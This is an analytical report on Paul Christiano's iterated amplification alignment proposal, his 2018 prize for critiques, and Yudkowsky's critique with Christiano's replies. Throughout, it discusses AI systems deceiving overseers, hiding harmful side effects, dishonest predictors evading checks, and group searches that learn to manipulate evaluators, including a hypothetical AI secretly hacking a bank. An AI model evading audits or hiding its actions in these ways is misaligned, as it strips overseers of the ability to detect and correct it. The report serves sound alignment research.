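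A count of the notes in the posts leaves out another correction, which Christiano made in a reply to Wei Dai. In "Clarifying 'AI alignment'", Christiano wrote that he liked broader definitions of alignment less, partly because they included problems he considered much less urgent. Dai objected that the narrow definition made other problems seem less important, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI systems. Christiano replied, "I think I shouldn't have written" the sentence, and added that it was bad to use a definition to set research priorities by implication. The republished post still contains the sentence, with no note about the correction.

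### Numbers in a later interview

Christiano gave many more numbers when he talked to Filan in 2021. He gave a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI would be able to do most human work much faster, and then take over most jobs. He put the chance at about 25% within twenty years and about 50% within forty. He also guessed that the failure to align AI makes the future 10–20% worse in expectation.

Filan asked whether the last figure described the damage if alignment failed or the average over worlds where it failed and worlds where it did not. Christiano said that it was the average, and that humanity would lose close to 100% of its potential in a complete failure. His figure would therefore imply a 10–20% chance of failure if every failure were complete, and a higher chance if some were only partial.

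He often hedged these figures with "maybe" or "something like that", but they still make it easier to see where he and other people disagree. He expected one to five years to pass between AI effectively doubling human productivity and AI making human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance of this taking only a month. Christiano's estimate was at least twelve times as long, though both men could have called the transition "fast".

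## The 2018 prize for arguments that the approach is doomed

In *Prize for probable problems*, which LessWrong's *Bounties (closed)* dates to 8 March 2018, Christiano promised $10,000 for the best evidence that iterated amplification was doomed. He had already spent two years listing problems with the scheme himself. He wrote that many people endorsed this approach or a similar one as their current favourite, so learning about dealbreakers early would be extremely valuable.

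Entrants had to post a link in the comments by 20 April. They could submit a paper, a blog post, code or any other argument or evidence, including work published before the announcement. Christiano would choose one to three favourites and award them at least $10,000 in total.

Christiano was already running the AI Alignment Prize, a contest for alignment work in general, with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. According to *AI alignment prize winners and next round*, it attracted more than 40 entries in two months and paid six winners a total of $15,000, three times the planned sum. The new contest paid only for criticism of Christiano's own approach.

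### Six obstacles

Christiano gave six examples of obstacles that he thought might "totally kill" the approach:

1. Some important parts of human thinking may be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to break safely into pieces.
2. Amplification may fail to get around the basic problems MIRI was studying, and so work only once people understand thinking much better.
3. Amplification may magnify certain errors, or certain kinds of harmful optimisation, that nobody can easily control.
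4. Corrigibility may be incoherent, too hard to learn or too weak to protect against wrong predictions, or amplification may destroy it.
5. It may be impossible to guarantee that a trained system stays safe in the worst case.
6. Informed oversight may be impossible even if amplification works well, especially when the overseer has to recognise catastrophic behaviour.

Many MIRI researchers already believed something close to the second. By including it, Christiano offered prize money for a good argument that their research programme was unavoidable.

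A commenter asked how Christiano could expect AI risk to reduce the future's value by only 10–20% when so many separate things might go wrong. Christiano did not answer the question in the thread. If each of the six obstacles had an independent 20% chance of being fatal, for example, the chance that none was fatal would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. This is compatible with Christiano's estimate because the obstacles are not independent and the future could go well by some route other than iterated amplification.

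### What a critic had to show

Christiano was most excited about criticism that "plays both sides", in which the critic raises a problem, tries the plausible repairs and shows that they systematically fail. Finding a possible problem was not enough, because he already knew of plenty.

Showing that the approach is doomed is much harder than finding a flaw in it. For example, the voting scheme in "Reliability amplification" is flawed because copies of a system share blind spots. To show that this flaw is fatal, a critic would have to argue that no way of combining the copies could get around it, including ways nobody has proposed. Christiano had made the same point in "Prosaic AI alignment" against people who thought the problem could not be solved, and he was now inviting them to try to make that argument.

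Wei Dai asked how anyone could do this when the problems had only informal definitions. If a critic defined a problem formally and proved that it had no solution, a defender could always choose a different definition. Christiano replied that he had been "doubly sloppy". He wanted an informal argument for the informal conclusion that people would not find a way around the problem. A mathematical proof might help, but he did not think it would convince many people on its own.

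Christiano let critics use strange scenarios and adversaries, because he hoped for a method that worked even under extremely pessimistic assumptions. When a reader asked for concrete tests, he gave a few. Evidence that alignment would always add one or ten times the cost of the unaligned system would qualify for the prize, because he wanted that proportion to fall towards zero. Evidence that the extra cost would grow faster than the cost of the unaligned system would mean the approach was doomed. An entrant could also qualify by identifying a clear point at which the scheme would stop scaling.

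Wei Dai also asked for examples of arguments that had changed Christiano's mind. He gave three.

The first was an earlier comment by Wei Dai himself about security amplification. Christiano said it had ruled out some lines of argument and forced him to lower his overall goals. He also said the point was simple enough that he should have seen it in advance. He thought the scheme survived in a slightly different form.

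The second was a post by Jessica Taylor, first author of MIRI's machine-learning agenda. It concerned Solomonoff induction, an idealised way of making predictions by considering every program that could have produced the data. Some of those programs might predict well only to gain influence. One proposed repair was to weight the possibilities by their importance, but Taylor argued that this would fail completely if the weights were even slightly wrong. Christiano became very sceptical of all repairs of this kind, and more sceptical of direct attempts to make such a predictor safe.

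The third example very probably explains why Christiano removed ensembling from his list of reliability methods, a correction for which he gave no reason at the time. In ensembling, disagreement among the models can trigger a request for help. Taylor and others at MIRI persuaded him that an honest model would need a noticeably longer description than a dishonest one. There would then be many simpler dishonest models to rule out, so even a good limit on the number of requests for help would be mediocre.

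All three arguments came from MIRI researchers or readers close to MIRI. None used heavy mathematics, and each time Christiano said which of his beliefs had changed. By this report's standard, they are therefore good evidence of agreement, though Christiano came to agree with his readers rather than the other way around.

### Corrigibility in small pieces

Christiano gave Wei Dai $5,000 for the post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Dai starts with the example of a good translator, who relies on knowledge of both languages that she cannot put into words and can use only when she sees whole sentences. If many overseers translate a sentence together and each sees only a small piece, as security amplification requires, they lose much of this knowledge.

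Christiano had already accepted this loss. He proposed using an "impoverished overseer" who could answer only the billion most common queries, and letting the system learn the missing skills later from outside sources such as texts and human experts.

Wei Dai thought corrigibility might depend on the same kind of knowledge. When he examined how he was corrigible himself, he found that he built a model of the user, used it to interpret the request, and then balanced the request against the user's values and the need to keep the user in control. He could not fully explain how he did this. An overseer who sees only fragments would probably take requests too literally and fail to notice when they were ambiguous.

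He then argued that the obvious repair, having the system learn about corrigibility from people outside it, fails for the same reason as the original design. If the system shows these people large amounts of material, it may corrupt them and learn their corrupted ideas. If it shows them small pieces, it will not get all the information it needs. This is close to what Christiano had asked for, since it addresses the repair as well as the original design.

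Christiano called the post a "reasonable but not decisive objection". His main reply was that Wei Dai expected too much of corrigibility. Wei Dai had imagined asking an AI system to make some money and having it secretly hack into his bank because it did not know that he would object. Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a competent system would probably avoid. In his view, the system would be incorrigible if it hid the hack because it knew that Wei Dai would correct it. William Saunders, who won the third award, classified the same example as a failure of intent.

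Wei Dai admitted that he had "seriously misunderstood" the term "corrigibility" and added a warning to the top of his post. The mistake was understandable, because Christiano had written in *Corrigibility* that he wanted AI systems to help him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, which seems to require a good understanding of people. Christiano explained that he meant systems that help as well as they can, however limited their ability. He said that even this was not exactly right and that he had no simple definition.

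Stuart Armstrong (2018) attacked corrigibility from another direction in *The limits of corrigibility*, arguing that the concept makes no sense without a full understanding of human values and is redundant with one. Christiano replied that if there was a useful concept like corrigibility, it had "definitely not been pinned down yet", and that nobody had a training method they believed would ensure it. In this broader admission, he conceded a good part of the fourth obstacle, though not that it was fatal.

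Christiano still hoped to find a small "core" of reasoning that would avoid incorrigible behaviour from the start and get better at understanding people as amplification continued. Wei Dai worried that, until it understood people well, the system would either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano did not think the system would necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, because an assistant's safety depends on more than understanding the user.

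Christiano and Wei Dai tried the idea on translation. Dai supplied a subtly ambiguous English sentence about children who could not sit still. Christiano's method was to cut the sentence in two at every possible place, ask what each half might mean, and then ask which combinations were plausible. This produced one meaning fairly easily, but he was not sure it would find the other without a very large database search or a deliberate hunt for nearby meanings.

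To translate in this way, a system has to learn how to analyse language. Wei Dai pointed out that machine learning could already produce translators but, as far as he knew, could not yet produce a system that did linguistics. Amplification might therefore have to learn a harder skill before the one people want, while a rival could learn to translate directly. Christiano accepted this as a "general restriction on iterated amplification". Wei Dai also could not see how the system would learn from a customer who sent back bad translations. Standard neural-network training automatically works out which parts of a network to adjust, but the human overseer does not change, and there was no obvious way to find the faulty step in a huge tree of questions.

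Earlier in the discussion, Wei Dai had asked why anyone needed a human overseer if the questions were so small and mechanical. Christiano thought that people would still be more flexible than hand-written rules. But he put the chance that an explicit algorithm could replace the person at about 50%, assuming the whole scheme works. He said he would have supported MIRI's work much more if he had thought it was making the best possible progress towards such an algorithm. He hoped to discuss this with people there and perhaps persuade them to change direction.

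### Running arbitrary programs

The second award, $3,000, went to a comment by Eric Langlois about meta-execution, a method in which many agents answer questions without any of them seeing the whole input. Langlois observed that the framework is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A Turing machine, the standard model of computation, reads and writes symbols on a tape. In meta-execution, one message could hold the tape's contents and another the machine's position on it.

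An attacker might therefore be able to make the system produce any output they wanted without corrupting any single agent. The input could describe a program, and the agents could carry it out through a long series of harmless-looking steps, with each agent seeing perhaps a symbol or two.

Langlois added that a particular set of agents need not be Turing complete just because the framework is. But he suspected that any set useful enough to answer general questions would be, because computing systems become Turing complete very easily. His best example was return-oriented programming, an attack in which a hacker makes a program do something new by stringing together only fragments of its own code.

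He also passed on a point from Saunders. The designers might have to accept that such inputs exist and hope they are hard to find, which was all that security amplification was meant to ensure. But agents that see less of the input are also worse at noticing that something is wrong with it, so the restriction that protects each agent could make the whole system easier to attack.

Christiano did not reply to this argument in the thread. When he announced the award, he called it an intuition pump for why security amplification was likely to be harder than people might think. That seems about right, since Langlois gave good reasons to distrust the restriction on its own but did not estimate how hard it would be to find a successful attack, or show that additional defences would fail.

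### How little the overseer may see

Saunders won $2,000 for *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, which explains a constraint that many readers had missed. He distinguished between a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between fifteen minutes and a day to look at as much of the input as they can, and a low-bandwidth overseer, who can respond only to inputs from a limited set and passes everything else along without looking at it.

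Christiano had guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders translated these numbers into more familiar terms. Two words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can already form

10,000² = 10⁸

phrases, and about seven words reach the upper figure. Ordinary English is more predictable, so the same range covers roughly 10 to 38 words of normal text. For pictures, it covers only 6 to 24 greyscale pixels.

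With so few possible inputs, one could in principle write down the person's response to each and replace the person with a lookup table. Writing 10⁸ responses at a minute each would take about 800 working years, which a large company could manage. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

One reason for optimism about the approach, that the AI would pick up common sense by learning to reason from people, applies mainly to the high-bandwidth version. Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to work, but in that version people first have to work out how to reason explicitly in tiny steps. A reader who combined the appeal of the first version with Christiano's confidence in the second would be too optimistic. Saunders was "more nervous" after working this out.

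Christiano had offered some evidence that tiny steps might be enough. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what an image shows, for instance, that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. They support each claim with simpler ones until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought an honest debater could win quite easily, and that this "pretty strongly" suggested amplification could classify images. The evidence seems weaker than that, because he played only three rounds and because a debater who has seen the whole image knows which details to point out, while low-bandwidth overseers would have to work them out from individual pixels.

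Christiano said that Saunders's account clearly explained a constraint that would make people less optimistic about his own scheme, and he classed it as a clarification rather than a new observation. The constraint also led to an argument in the prize thread, where a critic said that amplification could be aligned if it broke tasks into small enough pieces, or match the best systems if it did not, but apparently could not do both. Christiano answered that he was only trying to match particular learning algorithms, and that copying human expertise raised separate problems. He agreed that he should state the goal more carefully.

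### The contest as a test

The contest could not show whether iterated amplification would work, and Christiano did not claim it could. He wrote that the ideas he was interested in "have not been articulated clearly", so they might be totally wrong-headed and still be hard to refute. A lack of decisive objections would therefore be weak evidence for the approach.

Christiano also chose the winners himself, though he had reserved the right to delegate, and made "no promise that my decisions will be defensible". An author who judges his own critics may prefer objections he has already accepted. The awards partly fit that worry, since all three concerned difficulties he had mentioned in some form. But a judge who wanted to protect his proposal would have been unlikely to pay $2,000 for a clear explanation of why people should be less optimistic about it.

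Christiano warned that he probably would not have time to engage much with most objections, but he argued with Wei Dai at length and answered several entrants who did not win a prize. One of them objected that each new system has to recognise questions unlike those it was trained on, although nobody can yet produce examples of the questions later systems will face. Christiano agreed with the basic point. He was optimistic about training systems to avoid the truly dangerous mistakes, but said this might be the "diciest part of the scheme". The entrant said that writing the objection down had made them slightly less hopeful about amplification.

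It is harder to tell how far the entries changed Christiano's own view. The Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation that later ran a prize for arguments about AI, published its positions on the main questions and its thresholds for awarding prizes. Christiano published no comparable estimates before the contest or with the results. He said the process had helped clarify his thinking and had shown him where he could communicate more clearly.

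Wei Dai had likewise told Christiano that, of the writings by people Dai had argued with at length online, Christiano's on alignment tended to be the "hardest to understand and easiest to misunderstand". Christiano had already apologised for the trouble his unfinished ideas gave readers. He recognised that his critics were responding to ideas that often changed, and he was unsure how much of his thinking to publish in the meantime.

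## Yudkowsky's 2018 critique, published with Christiano's replies

On 16 March 2018, eight days after Christiano announced his prize, Yudkowsky wrote down his reasons for doubting that iterated amplification could work. MIRI published the piece in May, almost unedited, as *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, with Christiano's replies below the passages they answer. Yudkowsky warned that he might be attacking a straw man, since he did not claim he could state Christiano's view in a way Christiano would accept. He made seven main arguments.

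### 1. Aligned parts need not make an aligned whole

A large organisation can do harm even if every member means well. Yudkowsky said Christiano therefore needed a further assumption before he could call the whole system aligned.

Yudkowsky adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules so well that the room as a whole can converse in Chinese. If the room orders dinner, the man cannot ask for a dish he likes, because he doesn't know what the symbols mean. Yudkowsky argued that an agent's good intentions apply only to things the agent understands. Christiano had described amplification to him as people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with nobody seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued that letting the staff break the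 rules when they disapprove would not help, because they cannot tell whether the system is doing good or evil.

Christiano replied that he thought misalignment came from specific optimisation pressures. He therefore wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. He said he was not arguing that the whole would be good just because its parts were.

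This is the kind of narrower assumption Yudkowsky had asked for, so it partly answers him, but it moves the difficulty to the second step, which he had left open in 2016. Alex Zhu's *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives an example of the problem. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents suggests increasing the number of views. Another group pursues that subgoal competently, without knowing its purpose, and counts every view three times, even though no agent in the system is working against the operator.

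A LessWrong reader accused Christiano of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment. Christiano replied that removing it was his goal, and listed three sources of it that he was still struggling with: competition between people, the selection of ideas for how well they spread, and harmful scheming that sometimes appears in an individual's behaviour.

### 2. People who know only algebra would have to invent something they cannot understand

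Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that Christiano's system could never do. Yudkowsky named the invention of Hessian-free optimisation, a way to train a neural network using the curvature of its error without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian). For a network with a million adjustable weights, that table would have a trillion entries.

In Yudkowsky's version, each agent is clever but starts out knowing only arithmetic and can get as far as algebra in its one day. He picked this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough to use in a design. Acceleration gives people some feel for a second derivative, but this method has no similar metaphor. He concluded that the agents could succeed only by operating a program they did not understand, like an "immortal dog" trained to run a Turing machine. Their good intentions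 would have no effect on what the program did.

The method itself shows how both sides could be right. It only needs to know how the Hessian H acts on one direction *v* at a time, which one can estimate as

H*v* ≈ [g(*w* + ε*v*) − g(*w*)] / ε,

where *w* is the list of weights, g gives the slope of the error at any such list, and ε is a small number. One agent can calculate the first slope, another the second, and a third can subtract and divide, so the calculation splits up easily. But none of the three needs to know what it is for, and somebody still had to think of it.

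Christiano replied by offering a test, without answering Yudkowsky's argument. He said he could convince Yudkowsky by running an experiment, though not this one, because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought it was possible to do things that looked harder to him, but he did not know what Yudkowsky would consider harder.

The LessWrong comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* go further. In one reply, the commenter, very probably Christiano, argued that calculus was a bad example because people can formalise it and share out anything formal among many workers. Intuition would then only be a faster way to reach conclusions that people could also reach by following the formal rules. This answers the claim that short-lived agents could never use calculus, but does less to explain how they would invent it. The reply also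 raises the problem of how anyone could tell that a theory only makes predictions, and isn't itself pursuing a goal, if nobody understands it except by manipulating symbols.

Another reader tried to find the point where work can no longer be split up. Christiano had asked whether 100,000 scientists, working for a week each in turn, would really fail to match one scientist working for a year. The reader thought they could probably match him, with about 1,900 times as much labour, since a week is long enough to learn what the others have found and add something. But the reader doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist's week, even with roughly 40,000 times as much working time, unless they became "human transistors". If this is right, no number of extra people can make up for turns that are too short.

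Christiano also seems to have written a comment predicting good demonstrations "within something like 1-2 years" that people could break up tasks like this one. Two years later a reader asked whether any had appeared, and was told that none had and that progress on easier physics questions had been reasonable but much slower than hoped. The experiment that was supposed to settle the matter had not done so, though the missed forecast does not show that Yudkowsky's objection was correct.

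### 3. Thinking for longer helps only if the thinker can judge the result

Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's AlphaGo comparison because Go has an exact measure of success. He imagined a network whose moves get somewhat better if it runs for longer. One could train a second network to go directly to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run the second for 200 more steps, and repeat the process. But he argued that if the original network stops improving at some point, the whole series will too, because the only measure of whether a move is good comes from the network's own evaluations.

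Christiano agreed that amplification cannot work better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people, even those with only a short time, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions humanity faces.

Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He believed that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things", but objected that other parts of the plan ruled such a civilisation out. Christiano had told him that each simulated person could run for only a day, because month-long runs would yield too few training examples. 30,000 days of human work would yield 30,000 one-day examples but only 1,000 month-long ones. Yudkowsky also understood that the realistic version would start with agents less intelligent than an average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live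 for a day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

Christiano's reply therefore answers the objection if the human is a scholar with decades to work, but not if the human is a newcomer who has to start over every day. The claim that humans would eventually succeed is much easier to believe of the scholar.

### 4. A clever group may learn to fool its own members

Yudkowsky suggested that a large enough group of agents might carry out a search cleverer than any of them. He gave the example of a genetic algorithm, which generates candidates, keeps the best and varies them. He expected that if the search kept whatever earned the most approval from members with an IQ of 90, it would find ways to manipulate them.

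Christiano replied "Definitely agree" and added that this would put everyone "back to square one". Amplification works only if people can make the system more capable without such a search. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far mental work can be broken into parts, and he hoped to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them.

Christiano conceded the danger, and the remaining question is how often hard thinking needs a search of this kind. A further reply in the comments suggested that the system could replace a stroke of creative insight by trying a very large number of ideas and having other agents evaluate them. The search might turn up an idea that attacks the evaluators, but they could have far more resources than the search does. Whether that is enough depends on whether judging an idea securely can itself be split into small pieces. The reply still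 moves the problem without solving it, though the new question is more specific than the one Yudkowsky started with.

### 5. A program can solve a Rubik's Cube and do something else too

Yudkowsky next raised what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. A developer might ask an AI system for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube (X). The developer can easily test for X by running the program and counting its moves. But the program might also use the computer's memory chips to transmit mobile-phone signals (Y), and it can still score just as well as one that only solves the cube.

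The developer wants a program built for X and nothing else, and nobody can write a simple score for that. A careless team can train on the easy test and finish sooner. Yudkowsky thought difficulties of this kind could plausibly add two years to a project, though he didn't think the problem was unsolvable.

Christiano first made a point about language, saying that reinforcement learning selects an agent only for X, but the agent it finds may be trying to achieve Y, so its actions can serve both. He then proposed two steps. The first is informed oversight by a smarter overseer, for example with an agent that shares part of its network with a system that explains the agent's decisions. In the second, developers look for situations in which the agent is especially likely to behave badly, or for a proof or an understanding of its workings that shows it won't.

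Christiano called both problems hard and said that solving them also required amplification to work, because amplification has to produce the smarter overseer. His reply therefore treated the hidden side effect as part of research problems he had already named. He wrote that he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could show that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible.

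In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Zhu explained the oversight step as something like a tax audit. The overseer examines only a few actions thoroughly but punishes deception so severely that it isn't worth the risk. Suppose the overseer audits a fraction *p* of actions and detects a fraction *d* of the deceptions it audits. If an undetected deception gains the agent G and a detected one costs it C, deception doesn't pay when

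*p* × *d* × C > (1 − *p* × *d*) × G.

If the auditor checks 1% of actions and detects every deception among them, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain. If the auditor catches only one in ten of the deceptions it audits, the penalty has to be more than 999 times the gain. If the auditor can't detect Y at all, no penalty is large enough. Yudkowsky was asking about side effects that nobody would notice, whereas frequent audits and harsh penalties help with an agent that might get caught.

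### 6. An exact imitation of a person would be safe, but hard to get

An exact imitation of a person would avoid the Rubik's Cube problem completely, because it would have that person's properties and no others. Yudkowsky considered this the central interesting idea in capability amplification. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would also be trustworthy, and Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable giving Christiano "the keys to the universe", expecting Christiano to hand them back later.

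He then argued that imitating somebody exactly is harder than outperforming them. Writing a program that beats the Go player Shuusaku is easier than writing one whose games a scholar cannot distinguish from Shuusaku's. A person is much cleverer than a pocket calculator but needs pencil and paper to imitate one. An AI system that imitated people perfectly would need to be able to represent whole human brains, and Yudkowsky could not see how it would be anything less than a superintelligence. He concluded that Christiano's procedure for making powerful AI safe would require an extremely powerful AI before it could start.

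A rougher imitation would be easier to build, but its safety would depend on what kind of mistakes it makes. Yudkowsky thought an imitation that behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would be fairly safe. One that people merely can't tell from a human in conversation could be hiding anything that people can't detect. If an imitation's outputs are only close to the person's by some mathematical measure, he expected a clever adversary to find harmful outputs that are just as close.

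Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach did not depend on it. He hoped to train imperfect imitations that would "mess up all over the place" without doing harmful optimisation, so that they could be much dumber without being misaligned. He thus conceded nearly all of the argument about exact copies, and his approach again relied mainly on informed oversight and reliability.

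Yudkowsky's point about the order of events remains. He thought that even an imitation of IQ-90 humans good enough to survive in a strange bureaucracy would require an AI able to slip "all kinds of shenanigans" past its makers. Christiano had given a better answer to this in a 2017 Facebook conversation, where he argued that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. The overseer would never have to control something far more capable than itself, and the first system would be less capable than a human.

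The same disagreement came up in the LessWrong comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, over Christiano's own 2014 comparison with evolution. In an interview, Yudkowsky had used the comparison to argue that training by gradient descent would produce minds with goals nobody intended. Christiano replied that evolution involved no effort to prevent this. Developers can test a system in situations where the intended goal and other goals would lead to different behavior, and can use a system nearly as intelligent to guide the training. He also thought that training an AI to be corrigible was more like breeding an animal for docility than breeding it to care about one precise thing. The next commenter agreed that the first point weakened the analogy. It is much less clear that using a nearly as intelligent system to guide training would work, because this assumes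 that the first overseers are already trustworthy enough to train the next ones.

In 2023 Yudkowsky returned to imitation in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, this time writing about real language models. These models learn by predicting the next word of human text, and he argued that predicting what somebody will write can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page gives the number 3,233 followed by its prime factors, 61 and 53. The writer could choose the primes and multiply them, but a system reading from left to right has to factor the number. With much larger primes, no system could do this in practice. Likewise, an actress who correctly guesses all of a person's mistakes isn't necessarily as error-prone as that person.

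This usefully extends the 2018 argument to the ordinary training of language models. The earlier version was about perfect copies, which Christiano did not expect to build. Language model training keeps rewarding improvement after a system reaches human level, and the system may not think in a human way at all. Some readers complained that the title claims more than the examples establish. A task can reward performance beyond human level without every system trained on it being superhuman, and Yudkowsky himself said that GPT-4 was still less intelligent than humans in many ways. GPT-4 could still write passable human prose, so a rough imitation evidently doesn't require a superintelligence. That leaves his 2018 argument about whether a rough imitation is safe largely unaffected.

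### 7. Sorting honest predictors from dishonest ones would cost too much

Much of the rest of the critique is about a method for getting faithful imitations from untrusted AI systems. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Christiano would train a million varied predictors and hope that at least one had no goal except accurate prediction. Where their predictions differed enough, he would check them against a real person and discard the predictors that did worse. Running a million predictors instead of one takes a million times as much computation.

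It would also take a great deal of human work. Yudkowsky imagined a bureaucracy that sends a quadrillion messages, in which a dishonest predictor tries to corrupt a billion. To give its fake messages some probability, the predictor has to take about one part in a million away from the real ones. Each check against a real person therefore lowers its standing only very slightly. After a million checks, its odds relative to an honest predictor have fallen to

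0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

of what they were. Getting to odds of 1,000 to 1 against it takes about seven million checks. With a million predictors, some can also gamble on uncertain messages, and around a thousand of them will get lucky enough to build up a 1,000 to 1 advantage first. Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million for this reason. Since every check requires a person to think for a day, that comes to about 56,000 working years. He suspected one might need that many for each bad predictor, though he said he could be wrong.

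Christiano replied that this was only one possible approach, which he had mentioned when Yudkowsky asked how anyone could solve the problem. It was a form of ensembling, and he had since dropped ensembling in favour of verification and interpretability. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, but his best guess was that a small fixed number of checks per bad predictor would be enough. He called that a tricky maths problem and less frightening than the others.

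So Christiano conceded the overhead and gave up the method. He disputed the number of checks without offering a calculation, so readers have only his judgment on that point. Yudkowsky's long refutation addressed a method Christiano no longer favoured, but it still rules out one way of trusting the imitators, which makes the alternatives more important.

### The complaint about free variables

All seven arguments support Yudkowsky's more general complaint that Christiano's answer to one objection would seem to make some other difficulty worse. Yudkowsky could see no "consistent simultaneous setting of the variables" that made the whole scheme work. The table lists the main conflicts he described.

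| Variable | Setting that solves one problem | Problem it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the imitation | Nearly perfect, so the copy keeps the person's good intentions | Only an extremely powerful AI could learn it |
| Time each person works | A month or more, so they can understand the task | Too few training examples |
| Ability of the people copied | High, so the group can reach difficult ideas | A more powerful AI has to do the copying |
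| Number of predictors | A million, so that one is probably honest | A millionfold increase in cost |
| Checks against real people | Millions, to find the dishonest predictors | The project needs huge numbers of trustworthy people |

Yudkowsky said he would start to take a practical interest in Christiano's approach if four conditions were met. AI systems would have to learn sufficiently good imitations, both of people and of amplified groups, before other AIs ended the world. Errors in the imitations would have to preserve the people's goodness. The amplified group would have to be able to perform a pivotal act, an action decisive enough to prevent a catastrophe from other AI systems, and stay aligned while doing so. Someone would also have to find a trustworthy way to produce the imitations, with perhaps 100 vetted people and a slowdown nearer 20 to 1 than a million to 1. As things stood,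 he thought a project that waited for enough computing power and human data would never start, one using weak AIs would fail, and one using a superintelligence would kill everyone.

Christiano's replies settle some of these variables. He accepts imperfect imitation, drops the million predictors, and requires the slowdown to be small. He was stricter about slowdown than Yudkowsky, considering even a tenfold one "almost totally doomed". He did not settle every variable, and each one he fixed made the proposal depend more on informed oversight, reliability and amplification, all of which were unsolved problems. His position was consistent, but Yudkowsky could reasonably say he still had not seen a design to evaluate.

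Christiano partly invited this complaint by spreading the proposal over so many posts, though taking one problem at a time is a sensible way to do research. A reader who wants to check the whole scheme has to work out whether the amplification assumed in one post can support the oversight assumed in another. Zhu wrote *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* after being very confused and asking Christiano for clarification many times, and earlier drafts still contained serious errors. He called it a common misconception that each new system learns entirely by imitating the amplified one. According to Zhu, imitation mainly gets a new system started, and most of the assurance comes from an overseer who rewards good behaviour and asks the system to explain its thinking.

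*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* bases its reading of the method "mainly on this post", referring to a single description of it. Using only one post avoids contradictions between posts and makes criticism easier to write, but the criticism may miss a safeguard described elsewhere.

A single document would probably have prevented some of the misunderstanding about imitation and the million predictors. It would still have lacked the missing solutions, because Christiano did not know how to do informed oversight in 2018, but the gap would probably have been easier to see.

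### Why Yudkowsky remained excited

Yudkowsky concluded that his objections added up to a fundamental failure, and that the scheme could not produce an aligned, powerful AI unless somebody already had an aligned superintelligence. Yet he wrote twice that he was still excited by Christiano's thinking. He recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano said he could use, and wished that amount were larger.

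Yudkowsky praised the proposal mainly for exact imitation, which he called a "genuinely different viewpoint" because it avoids the dangers of training a system to maximise approval. He said the idea that a trustworthy imitation of human behaviour would prevent many of the default disasters might prove vital at some point. This praise is awkward because Christiano had told him that perfect imitation was implausible and that he wasn't relying on it.

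Yudkowsky also had low expectations of everyone. He could not point to any MIRI paper that would work to align an advanced AI, and thought it odd to expect a workable scheme at that stage. He considered any thought that squarely attacked one of the difficulties "a large and unusual accomplishment", even if it created new difficulties. By that standard, he could admire the work and reject the scheme without contradiction. His praise is good evidence that he took Christiano seriously, but not that he had become more confident in amplification.

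In his overall reply, Christiano accepted that the difficulties were legitimate but thought most of them would also affect MIRI's approach, which was based on agent foundations. He said progress on decision theory or on reasoning under logical uncertainty would help a little, but working on them seemed to him like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He made an exception for a plan to build advanced AI without large-scale machine learning, though he considered doing without it a very serious handicap. One reader answered that MIRI's Nate Soares expected a mixture of ordinary machine learning and other methods, so "without" was too strong. Christiano's comparison is a fair response to somebody choosing between research programmes, but it doesn't show that his own will succeed, and Yudkowsky had not claimed that MIRI's would.

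### How much of it came from conversation

Yudkowsky began the critique by naming two written descriptions of the scheme, ALBA and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", then mostly argued with things he remembered Christiano saying. The example of workers passing around phone numbers came from their second-to-last long conversation, and the algebra example came from their last discussion. The one-day limit, the agents less intelligent than average, the million predictors and the "gigantic government project" collecting millions of samples also came from conversation.

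This is a problem for other readers, who cannot look up what Christiano said or how tentatively he said it. Two people can also leave a conversation with different ideas of which statements were examples and which were commitments, as Yudkowsky and Christiano did with the predictors. Christiano said he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's account of the problems, "though not his account of my current beliefs". Some of the critique was therefore already out of date, or mistaken about his views, when it was published.

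In their exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano reached specific disagreements that the essays had not. When Christiano challenged him to name a bottleneck, Yudkowsky gave the Hessian-free example. The published replies also showed readers which claims Christiano would defend. Without them, a reader might have continued to think that the plan needed perfect copies of people and a million predictors.

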